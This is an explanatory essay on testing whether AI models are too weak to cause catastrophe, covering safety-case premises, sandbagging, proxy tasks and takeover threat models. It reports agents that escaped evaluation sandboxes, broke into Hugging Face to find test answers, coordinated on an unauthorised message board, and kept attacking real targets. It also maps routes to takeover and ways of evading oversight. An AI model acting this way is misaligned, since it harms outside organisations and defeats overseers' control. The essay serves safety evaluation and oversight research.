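# Testing whether AI models are too weak to cause catastrophe: which tasks to use and why to start early

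## What it means to say that a model is too weak to cause catastrophe

The inability argument is that an AI model is safe because it lacks the skill to cause a catastrophe, and would still lack it if its developer removed every restriction. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) set out the argument premise by premise and compare an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet, regardless of any locks or guards.

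Clymer and colleagues wrote for developers who may have to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and autonomous driving already write such cases. The inability argument is attractive for AI because testers can check much of it directly, by giving the model a task that a route to catastrophe would require and seeing whether it fails.

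### Terms

Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as large-scale devastation of a severity fixed in advance, for example thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sets a higher threshold of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or a serious disruption of the political order. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe under the second definition may still be able to cause one under the first. Clymer and colleagues' definition also covers human misuse. If terrorists killed thousands with a pathogen that they could hardly have made without a chatbot's help, the chatbot would have caused a catastrophe.

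Takeover is a narrower idea, meaning that AI systems gain control over people or institutions and people cannot reverse it. An example would be a group of AI systems that controlled a government's communications and weapons and that nobody could shut down. Locking a company out of its computers for an afternoon would not qualify, because the staff could get back in.

A model, such as GPT-4, is a trained program made up of a very large set of numbers (its weights) that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, without a person approving each step. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents at the company now monitor training runs, launch new ones and write code. OpenAI estimates that the agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to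 four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October.

A scaffold is the software that turns a model into an agent by letting it use tools and take many steps. It might pass the model's commands to a computer, return the results and keep notes on what the model has already tried. The choice of scaffold can greatly affect a test score. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with one specialised scaffold and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral one. A low score may therefore reflect a poor scaffold more than a weak model, which makes it harder to conclude from the score that the model is harmless.

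A threshold is the test result at which a developer stops claiming that a model lacks a dangerous capability. For example, a developer might drop the claim once a model succeeds at a hazardous task in one attempt out of ten. Real thresholds are often less precise. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Someone still has to define that speedup as a quantity that a test can measure. By the time AI reaches that point, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

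The time horizon is the most common yardstick for how capable an agent is. Testers give a model many tasks that skilled people have also done, note how long the people took, and fit a curve of the model's success rate against that time. The curve falls as the tasks get longer, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which it crosses one half. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, calculates the horizon for any success rate *p* as

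$$\text{horizon at } p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β expresses how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. At *p* = 0.8 the bracket equals one quarter. If β were 1, a value chosen here for easy arithmetic, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% would have a 3-hour horizon at 80%. The hours are human working hours; the model itself may need far less time, or more.

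*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's time-horizon estimates: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT; 4 minutes for GPT-4; 3 hours for GPT-5; and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had.

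These figures come from tidy software tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived, citing METR's own list of how they differ from real work: software scores every answer, no other agents take part, resources are seldom scarce and few mistakes have serious consequences. A takeover attempt would face opponents, and a mistake could ruin it. A long time horizon is therefore weak evidence that a model could take over, but a very short one is fairly good evidence that it could not.

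### The argument and its six premises

Suppose that a takeover plan requires a model to run copies of itself on rented servers for months. Any version of that plan includes keeping a single server running for a week, which involves paying the bill, restarting programs that crash and answering a notice from the hosting company. Testers rent a server and give the model this task. If the model fails every time, even after training on records of engineers who kept their servers running, it cannot do something the plan requires. It therefore cannot carry out the plan, however good it is at other things.

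If a model fails at a step the plan requires, that is a reason to think it can't carry out the plan, but succeeding at the step doesn't show that it can. When a model keeps the server up for a week, its developer loses one reason for ruling the plan out, but the model may still be unable to take over anything because the plan has many harder steps.

To get from a failed test to the claim that a model cannot cause a catastrophe at all, a developer needs more than this. Clymer and colleagues give six premises, which come to the following:

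1. A red team, meaning a group of people who play the attacker, has listed strategies by which users or the AI systems themselves could cause a catastrophe if nothing restricted the systems.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, chosen so that a system unable to do them is also unable to carry out the strategies.
3. The systems fail the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training aimed at those same tasks.
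4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the systems have.
5. The systems will go on failing throughout their deployment, even as they learn or as people modify them.
6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with users and with the systems themselves.

Evaluators need proxy tasks because some abilities are too dangerous to test directly. Nobody can responsibly let a model try to build a biological weapon, so Clymer and colleagues suggest asking it a set of questions on the subject, with 50% correct answers as the threshold. For systems that might support themselves and multiply on the internet, their example of a proxy task is opening an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. For systems that might break into a developer's servers and steal a more powerful model, their example is finding flaws in login checks when given the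 relevant information.

All of these tasks are much easier than the plans they stand for, so failing one is evidence that a model can't carry out the plan, provided the plan requires that task. In the server example, a human accomplice could look after the machine, so a model that fails the test could still carry out the plan. The red team must then find another task that the plan requires even with the accomplice, or stop claiming that the model is too weak for that plan.

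One success is enough to show that a model can do a task, but a failure may only mean that the testers prompted it badly, since careful prompting sometimes raises performance a great deal, or that the model was sandbagging, deliberately performing below its ability. Clymer and colleagues therefore call for fine-tuning, in which the red team does the tasks itself, records what it did and trains the model on the recordings. If the model still fails after that, the failure is much stronger evidence that it cannot do the task, though not conclusive. The model might be able to do the task in a way that the recordings do not show, or the recordings might be too few or too alike. Clymer and colleagues concede that the assumptions behind this use of fine-tuning were not well understood when they wrote.

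A model's abilities can also change after the test. Some systems learn in use, and anyone who holds the weights can train a model further. A developer can retest the model at intervals and withdraw it if it becomes dangerous, but this works only if the weights are secure, because published weights can't be withdrawn. The developer can also forecast the improvement and leave a margin for it. An illustrative safety case by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected gains from better prompts and scaffolds, plus gains from further training that uses about a tenth of the original computation. Once improvements use up that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

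Clymer and colleagues single out the comparison between the red team and everyone else as the premise that may be difficult to justify. A red team will miss strategies, and it will almost certainly not find the best scaffold for a given task. They note that chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, substantially raised the abilities of existing models. To argue that the red team is good enough, a developer would have to work out who the likely attackers are, what resources they have and how badly they want to succeed. If the worry is that the model itself might think of a plan, the developer could test how well it plans. The simplest remedy for all these gaps is a large margin between what the model can do and what a catastrophe would require. Their example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe is GPT-2, a model from 2019.

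The argument works only if all its premises are true. The list of strategies and the failed tests are matters of record, but the other four premises are judgments: that the plans need the tasks, that training reveals ability, that nothing important will change, and that the red team is good enough. A reviewer who was 95% sure of each, and treated them as independent, would be about 81% sure of all four. If a premise is false, the argument no longer rules out a catastrophe, though one may still be unlikely. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe. Being 81% confident in the argument is far from enough to support such a low probability, unless there is other evidence or the model fails the tests by so wide a margin that the doubts hardly matter.

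### What developers have used it to justify

AI developers have used this argument mainly to justify releasing models without heavier safeguards. Buhl and colleagues found it implicit in the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Magic had published by October 2024. A safety framework is a company policy that lists dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them and states which extra protections the company will add if a model crosses one. The company can release a model below every threshold with its ordinary protections. In Buhl and colleagues' illustrative case, that means release to anyone with a free online account. They also point out that a company that fully follows its framework may still need to explain why a model below the thresholds is safe.

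Inability has also served as a reason for doing less about security. Clymer and colleagues cite a commitment by Anthropic to take specific measures to protect a model's weights if the model can survive and replicate on the internet. As they reconstruct the reasoning, either the model must be unable to replicate on its own, or the company must both secure the weights and monitor what the model does on its servers. The company can therefore postpone these expensive measures for as long as the model cannot replicate.

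Clymer and colleagues consider tests of dangerous capabilities strong evidence and practical to run, but they expect the method to stop working as models improve. A system able to automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities too. In certain areas, developers can already no longer rely on these tests to show that their models are too weak. In November 2026, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, in a document quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A developer that can't show its model is too weak has to argue instead that its safeguards would stop the model, that the model reliably behaves well, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for its safety.

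In mid-2026, the case that AI models would not catastrophically escape human control still rested largely on their inability to do so. When METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it said it had focused on capability because this was "a more important limiting factor" for catastrophic loss-of-control risk in current models. It expected alignment, or whether a model behaves as people intend, to matter more as capabilities improve. METR based its judgment about current models on several kinds of evidence because the model's cheating had prevented a reliable estimate of its time horizon. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result.

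For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR asked whether AI agents inside those companies could start a rogue deployment, a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they could not hide a sizeable one from an active investigation or keep it going against a determined effort by the company to shut it down. The agents could finish some software projects that would take experts weeks, but they were markedly weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

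This is a more modest claim than the one Clymer and colleagues described. The infant robber in their example cannot steal the diamond even from an empty house, whereas METR's finding depends in part on a company that investigates and fights back. METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months. By November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

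## Why the checks must begin long before takeover is plausible

There are four reasons to test a model for abilities that it almost certainly lacks. Nobody can safely try out a takeover, so the evidence has to come from easier tasks. A model strong enough to take over could also pretend to be weak, so failed tests are least informative for the most dangerous models. Safeguards take time to build. Finally, models become more capable between tests, and companies start using them internally. The case for early testing also assumes that measurable, less dangerous abilities appear before the dangerous ones, which critics dispute.

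### Nobody can test a takeover by letting one happen

Carmakers test cars by crashing them and by driving them on quiet roads. If they miss a fault, the worst result is usually a handful of accidents and a recall. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR in 2023 on the ideas behind company safety frameworks, explains in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, on the blog Cold Takes, why AI safety research is not as simple. If evaluators gave a model a real chance to take control and it succeeded, they could not recall it.

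Researchers can safely give a model a staged chance to take over, but they may learn little from it. Karnofsky compares the developer to King Lear, who divides his kingdom between the daughters who flatter him and learns what they think of him only after giving up his power. A model that aimed to avoid shutdown could behave well in every test, then change its behaviour once people could no longer stop it. Volkswagen's engines did something similar without any intelligence, turning on their emissions controls in the laboratory and giving off up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road. Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught the company by testing cars on real roads and working out what the engine software did. Neither method carries over easily to AI, because nobody should give a model a real opportunity to disempower people, and researchers still understand little of what goes on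 inside a model.

Whether a model could get power is an easier question than what it would do with power, because evaluators can break the first question into parts, such as whether the model can keep one server running for a week. Evidence that it can't do these things means evaluators don't need to predict its behaviour, but they can collect that evidence only while the model is still unable. Once it can do the parts, they again face King Lear's problem of having to judge how it would behave with power from how it behaves without it.

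### A strong model can fail on purpose

To take over, a model would have to plan over long periods, anticipate opponents and hide what it was doing. It would need much the same skills to sandbag convincingly. A model without these skills is unlikely to fail a test as part of a plan, though it may still fail because of poor prompting.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the probability before the test that the model is dangerous, and *f* the probability that a dangerous model appears to fail, by accident or on purpose. Assume that a harmless model always fails. After a failure, the probability that the model is dangerous is

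$$P(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{failure}) = \frac{pf}{pf + (1-p)}$$

These numbers are invented for illustration. Early on, the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, and a dangerous model would appear to fail 10% of the time. The formula gives 0.005 divided by 0.955, or about 0.5%. Later, the developer puts the chance of danger at 50%, and a dangerous model would appear to fail half the time. For the same result on the same test, the formula now gives 0.25 divided by 0.75, or about 33%.

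| Chance of danger before the test | Dangerous model appears to fail 10% of the time | Dangerous model appears to fail 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 9% | 33% |

As the table shows, the higher starting probability contributes more than the faking to the worse result in the late case. Arguably, the example therefore assumes its conclusion. But a developer can't simply choose to start from 5%. It needs some reason to think the model is probably harmless. The best reason is usually a record of earlier, weaker models clearly failing similar tests, and a developer that starts late doesn't have that record.

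The formula can also be used to work out how reliable a test must be to bring the chance of danger down to the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues mention. If the chance starts at 5%, the test can miss a dangerous model no more than about 2% of the time. If it starts at 50%, the limit falls to about one time in a thousand.

Running more tests helps little if a dangerous model is failing on purpose, because it will probably fail the second test too. The early figure of 0.5% then hardly changes. If dangerous models fail only by accident, 10% of the time and independently on each test, two failures lower that figure to about 0.05%.

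The weak point of this argument is that a model might be able to sandbag but have no reason to. Experiments are needed to find out how often models deliberately underperform, and the section "Making sure that a failed test shows inability" covers them. Even if models do underperform deliberately, early testing offers some protection. Scores from a series of weaker models give evaluators a trend, and a new model that scores well below it on tasks its predecessors could do deserves a closer look.

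### Safeguards take time to build

If a developer waits until a test shows danger before it starts work on safeguards, it will have a dangerous model and inadequate protection until that work is finished. Anthropic's experience in 2026 gives some idea of how long this can take. In early April, its security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated researchers out of model training, and paused work on most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met the criteria for returning to their old jobs. This round of work alone therefore took a well-funded company two or three months, and the company still overlooked the outside partners who tested its models.

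Some safeguards may take longer, because nobody yet knows how to build them. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky notes that getting models to refuse harmful requests reliably, without also refusing nearly everything else, was an unsolved problem, with no guarantee of when it would be solved.

The primer proposes that developers plan for this with if-then commitments. A developer promises that if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and that it will delay deployment or development if they aren't. Karnofsky calls the capability a tripwire. In his main example, the tripwire is the ability to advise a nonexpert well enough to give them a substantial chance (say, more than 10%) of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The nonexpert has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. If a model reaches this tripwire,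 the developer may release it only in settings where determined users reliably fail to get such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them. If the developer can't do both, it should not deploy the model or even keep it.

Evaluators can measure this ability only through easier proxy tasks, so the developer acts when the results suggest that the tripwire is near. Without early tests, the developer would have no buffer in which to finish the protections before the model reaches the tripwire.

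If-then commitments also appeal to people who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive. Someone who expects them next year can support a commitment because it should soon bring protections, while someone who never expects them can support the same one because it should require little more than the tests. Karnofsky does not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large profits, and he thinks the idea will eventually need regulation and probably international coordination. He also accepts that early commitments may need an escape clause, which would free a developer from its promise if a competitor that had made no such promise was close to building more capable models.

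### Models change, and companies use them before release

A model can become more capable after a test even without further training. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which could exploit only 5% of the examples of a common software flaw in one set of tests. With a better scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

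Developers also use models internally before releasing them, and some models are never released. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic revealed it had an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. If developers tested only just before release, they would test such a model late or not at all.

How much this matters depends on the danger. A developer worried about criminals misusing a model can test the finished model and decide not to release it, provided nobody steals the weights first. But if the model might act on its own, Barnett and Thiergart point out that training it and using it internally could already lead to a loss of control. This seems to me the strongest of the four arguments for testing during training.

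 For takeover, a check that waits for the release date is in the wrong place.

### When the test itself does harm

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. To measure their full ability, it had made them less likely to refuse and left off the filters it applies to released products (OpenAI, 2026). The models ran in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and should have had no internet access. They got out and, over several days, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test problems.

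Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Redwood researcher, Greenblatt (2026), says about 1,200 agents were involved. The agents ran in separate sandboxes but communicated through an unauthorised message board.

OpenAI never planned to release the model most responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first entry on the message board to 12 May, during a training run. An internal team noticed such activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the board. They repaired the affected system, which happened to erase the messages, and the evaluations resumed. Within days the agents had a new board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging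 Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs. OpenAI had monitoring software that would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but was not running it on these evaluations.

Afterwards OpenAI locked away the model's weights, isolated its sandboxes more strictly and held back its largest planned training run of this kind. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes.

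OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents in which Claude models got into the systems of real organisations. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner. One model kept attacking after it recognised that its target was real. Another published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.

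Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It later revised that view, concluding in a fuller assessment that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. Its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter that the earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for about three months.

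Anthropic paused its cybersecurity evaluations while it added software that blocks attempts to escape a test and alerts a person. It also asked its partners to seal off their test environments by default, tell models explicitly what they may not touch, and confirm that every task has a solution. OpenAI had also run into the problem behind that last request. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

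The incidents show that tests grow more dangerous as models grow more capable, especially when evaluators remove safeguards to see a model's full capabilities. A developer that starts with weak models can find flaws in its test environment before its models can do much with them. It still has to act on what it finds, which OpenAI did not do in May. None of the incidents was an attempt at takeover, and they don't show that an earlier start would have prevented the harm, because neither company had started testing late. Anthropic had run cybersecurity evaluations since February 2025.

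### Paying for early tests

Small developers may be unable to afford months of expert testing for models that lag far behind the best. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for such developers, therefore starts with cheap, ready-made benchmarks. A developer compares its model's general abilities with those of the leading models of early 2024, and its knowledge in hazardous fields with that of leading models and human experts. On one set of questions about laboratory procedures, for example, human experts scored 79% and GPT-4o scored 57.4%. The template leaves the threshold blank for the developer to set well below both scores. These cheap tests are enough as long as the model stays below every threshold and the developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

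Once any of these conditions fails, fuller tests begin. The developer must try to get the model to do easier tasks that are prerequisites for the dangerous ones, using fine-tuning, good scaffolds and any other tools that help. It repeats these tests at least every six months, and for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute (computation adjusted for better training methods) of the last one tested. If it can't confirm within four weeks that its security matches the model's abilities, it halts frontier development. METR cautions that the measures for this second stage may be inadequate for companies building the most advanced models.

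Cheap tests also raise false alarms. In the Bayes example, harmless models always failed, but many will pass an easy task. Suppose that half of them do, that a dangerous model passes 90% of the time, and that the chance of danger before the test is 5%. A pass then raises that chance only to about 9%. A developer that stopped all work after every such pass would soon lose patience with testing. Under METR's template, the first response to a high score is a better test, so a false alarm requires only that extra test.

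### Whether a warning comes first

Early testing gives time to prepare only if precursor capabilities, the less dangerous abilities that evaluators use as warnings, appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart consider this assumption unjustified and describe two ways it could fail. A model may gain the dangerous capability so soon after the precursor that both appear between two scheduled tests. Or a single improvement, such as a new training method or a better scaffold, may bring both at once.

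Recent scores show that the first of these is a practical concern. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. In July the foundation measured Claude Opus 5 at 30%, and in September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with the neutral scaffold. An evaluator who tested the best available model every six months would have seen a score near zero and then one above 60%, whereas an additional test in July would have shown the rise under way. The puzzles are harmless, so the scores don't show whether a dangerous ability would arrive without a precursor, but they suggest that six months is a long interval between tests.

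More frequent testing shortens the wait for a warning, but it can't help if the precursor and the dangerous ability arrive together. If the precursor is a necessary part of the dangerous ability, as running a server for a week is part of running one for months, the dangerous ability can't come first, though both can arrive at the same time. If the precursor has merely tended to accompany the dangerous ability, as a high score on biology questions might accompany skill with weapons, the dangerous ability could come first. Testing with much easier tasks should leave a wider gap between the warning and the danger, but also cause more false alarms.

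Some experimental evidence suggests that precursors can give measurable notice, at least in very small models. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random starting point, and recorded when each learned to continue a repeated sequence by copying what had followed it before. Researchers already knew that a simpler mechanism, which looks back at the previous word or symbol, forms first. The time at which this mechanism formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models learned to copy (a rank correlation of 0.977), with a median notice of 975 training steps, or about 15% of the training. The models' overall error rate predicted the order equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice.

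Howe also trained models that could not learn to copy, to see whether the signal would raise false alarms. It raised none in the first artificial language. In a second language, where the simpler mechanism was useful on its own, it raised a false alarm in all ten such models, and Howe had to combine it with a measure of behaviour to eliminate the false alarms. Over 80 runs, the warning typically came about 84% of the way to the point when the ability appeared.

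Howe says he has not shown that the method works for frontier models. Most worrying abilities have no known precursor inside the model, and a company that trains one large model has no comparison runs. Even if the same proportion held, the warning for an ability that appeared on day 60 of training would come on about day 51. Nine days would be enough to stop the run but not to complete security work like Anthropic's, which took months.

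### Testing for the wrong things

Evaluators who start early have to guess which abilities will matter. Karnofsky concedes in his Carnegie Endowment primer that many current tests could look ill-conceived within a year or two. In his Cold Takes essay, he compares research on today's models to studying human medicine using only laboratory mice, because weak models may not show the behaviour that would make strong ones dangerous. Anthropic's incidents support his view, since the company had never before given its models a cybersecurity exercise with no permitted solution that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

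A badly chosen test can still lead to a useful safeguard, since many dangers call for the same protections. Securing a model's weights, for example, protects against both a thief who wants a weapon and a rival who would run the model carelessly. The larger risk is that passing irrelevant tests makes people complacent, and the remedy is to keep checking the tests against new evidence.

Researchers can also produce some of that evidence deliberately. Karnofsky suggests training models to show early versions of bad behaviour while they are too weak to do much harm. Anthropic did something similar after the July incidents. It reports training a model on 80 flawed training environments in which cheating was possible. In later tests, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems, more so than Anthropic's ordinary models. Another AI model simulated the computers in these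 tests, so no real systems were attacked.

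## Deriving test tasks from a takeover scenario

Evaluators can guess less about which abilities matter by starting from a written takeover scenario and working back to tasks that a model can safely attempt. The scenario need not be likely, but it must be specific enough for someone to ask whether the model could do a given step.

### The procedure

1. Write the scenario down, including its assumptions. An evaluator might assume that a company uses the model for AI research, that the model aims to escape control, and that nobody helps it.
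2. Split the scenario into steps. For example, the model gets copies of itself onto rented computers, earns money to pay for them, keeps the copies running for months while people try to shut them down, and uses that time to gain influence.
3. Mark the steps that no version of the plan can skip. Earning money is not one of them, because a supporter could pay. Keeping the copies running is.
4. List the other routes to takeover, then split and mark each of them in the same way.
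5. For each indispensable step, choose an easier task that evaluators can run safely, such as keeping one harmless program going on a rented server for a week.
6. Set the pass mark before anyone tests the model.

A scenario's assumptions determine what the tests derived from it can show. *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026), from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI models, describes several pathways by which a company could lose control of an AI system that it uses for research. In these pathways, the system is highly capable, though it may make mistakes or get caught, and it tends to pursue unintended goals in secret. The map covers only pathways in which the system carries out the harmful actions itself, so an evaluator would need another scenario to test for plans with human accomplices.

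Steps that consist only of beating the developer's own safeguards should not count as indispensable. An inability argument has to hold with those safeguards removed, so a model's failure to fool its developer's monitoring software can't rule out a route to takeover. That failure is evidence that the safeguards work, which supports a different argument. Hosting companies, banks and police would still exist without the safeguards, so a model's failure to cope with them can count toward an inability argument.

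The pass mark depends on how many attempts the plan allows. A model that succeeds at a step 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once if it can make 100 independent attempts unnoticed. If a single failure would expose the plan, a 1% success rate is much less worrying. Setting the mark in advance stops a developer from deciding, after seeing a high score, that the task was never important.

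### Closing every route

The table shows three simplified routes, loosely based on threat scenarios in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024). The capabilities are illustrative.

| Route | Pursue a plan for months | Run its own computers | Alter a successor's training | Persuade powerful people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread copies outside the company | Needed | Needed | | |
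| Give a stronger successor harmful goals | | | Needed | |
| Persuade leaders to hand over control | Needed | | | Needed |

A model that can't pursue a plan for months can't spread copies of itself for long or persuade leaders to hand over control. But it might still be able to alter a stronger successor's training in an afternoon and let the successor carry out the rest of the takeover, so its developer can't yet claim that it is too weak to bring one about. If the model also fails at altering a successor's training, it can't bring about a takeover by any of these three routes.

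The same logic puts an upper limit on the probability that a route is open. A route is open only if the model has every capability the route needs, so the probability can't be higher than that of the least likely capability. Adding these limits gives one for all the listed routes together:

$$P(\text{any listed route is open}) \le \sum_{\text{routes } r}\ \min_{c\text{ needed for }r} P(c)$$

Here *P*(*c*) is the probability, after testing, that the model has capability *c*. Suppose the evaluators put *P*(*c*) at 2% for pursuing a plan for months, 20% for running its own computers, 3% for altering a successor's training and 40% for persuading powerful people. The limits are then 2%, 3% and 2%, which add up to 7%.

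Having one of the capabilities in a route probably makes the others more likely. For example, a model that turned out to be able to plan for months would probably also be better than expected at running computers. Multiplying the probabilities within each route would therefore probably make the total too low, at about 4%.

### A template from cybersecurity

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through a similar procedure for cyberattacks. The template comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Its four main parts are a risk model, proxy tasks, a threshold and a result.

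A risk model combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, an AI system helps a technical non-expert find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as the water supply. The non-expert might be a data analyst who knows little or nothing about cybersecurity and can spend up to $1,000 and several weeks on the attack. This is one of seven tiers of attacker. The next tier up is the cybersecurity apprentice, who has one to three years of professional experience, and the highest tier is states that can spend up to $1 billion and several years on an operation.

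The proxy tasks are two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, in which players must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. One set tests finding flaws and the other tests exploiting them. To set the threshold, evaluators need to know how well attackers at each skill tier perform without the AI system. Ideally, they would measure this by watching people from each tier attempt the challenges. The system stays below the threshold if a non-expert using it still can't perform as well as an apprentice. If the attacker in the risk model were an apprentice, the threshold would be the performance of the next tier up.

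Goemans and colleagues call for tests in several set-ups, including one where people ask the system for help in a chat and another where an agent attempts the challenges alone or with occasional hints. Both matter because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent that does better than the attacker could by chatting with the model.

Evaluators can save work by starting with the "easiest" risk models, those that need the least sophisticated capabilities. If a system can't carry out even these, it is unlikely to manage harder attacks. This works for cyberattacks, where the types of attacker can be roughly ranked by skill. It is less useful for takeover, because none of the routes in the table above is clearly the easiest. Altering a successor's training and persuading a minister take different skills, so a model could be hopeless at one and good at the other.

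A developer that wants to release a model also has a reason to choose tasks the model does badly. Goemans and colleagues suggest that outsiders check the tasks and thresholds. They also warn that volunteers in an experiment may lack the motivation of real attackers, which would distort the human scores used to set the threshold.

AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* gives another reason to want a large margin: confidence in the argument should fall as scores approach the threshold, because the threshold may be wrong or the tests may not reflect the real ability.

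The template deals with human attackers who use AI. Goemans and colleagues leave systems that act on their own to future research.

### Apollo's capability graph

Balesni and colleagues, most of them at Apollo Research, applied the same kind of analysis to scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developer did not intend. They describe the testing of dangerous capabilities in four steps:

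1. Draw a graph in which each point is a capability and each arrow shows that one capability depends on or influences another.
2. Design tasks that measure the capabilities.
3. Run the tasks and turn each result into a probability that the model can do the task.
4. Combine these into a probability that the model has the dangerous capability at the top of the graph.

They note that evaluators seldom do all of this explicitly. Most never draw the graph, and few state probabilities.

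Their account of the reasoning behind scheming shows why drawing it helps. The model must first realise that someone with opposing goals can influence whether it achieves its own. It must then see that it should respond, and do so in at least one of three ways: playing along for now, evading or disabling the oversight, or changing the other party's goals. The first step is essential, but any one of the three responses is enough. If evaluators show only that a model can't disable oversight, it may still be able to play along, which is arguably the easiest response.

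Balesni and colleagues also show where such tests fit in an estimate of the overall risk:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{can scheme}) \times P(\text{schemes}\mid\text{can}) \times P(\text{harm}\mid\text{schemes})$$

An inability test can lower the first factor by showing that the model can't scheme, or the last by showing that it couldn't do serious harm even if it tried. The middle factor concerns what the model would choose to do, which a test of ability can't measure. They use the equation mainly to organise the argument, since they expect numerical estimates made with current methods to be badly calibrated.

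The result is trustworthy only if the graph contains every relevant capability and the tasks cover every point on it. Where a task is missing, evaluators need good evidence that a model that fails the existing tasks would also fail the missing one. Balesni and colleagues consider this hard to show because researchers often can't tell how well performance on one task predicts performance on another.

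### Ordering precursors by how close they are to danger

A graph shows which capabilities depend on which, but developers also want to know how close a model is to a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) therefore arrange what they call precursory capabilities by how close they are to a red line. A precursory capability is a simpler skill that a more dangerous action requires. The idea comes from event trees, which nuclear engineers use to trace how an accident could unfold.

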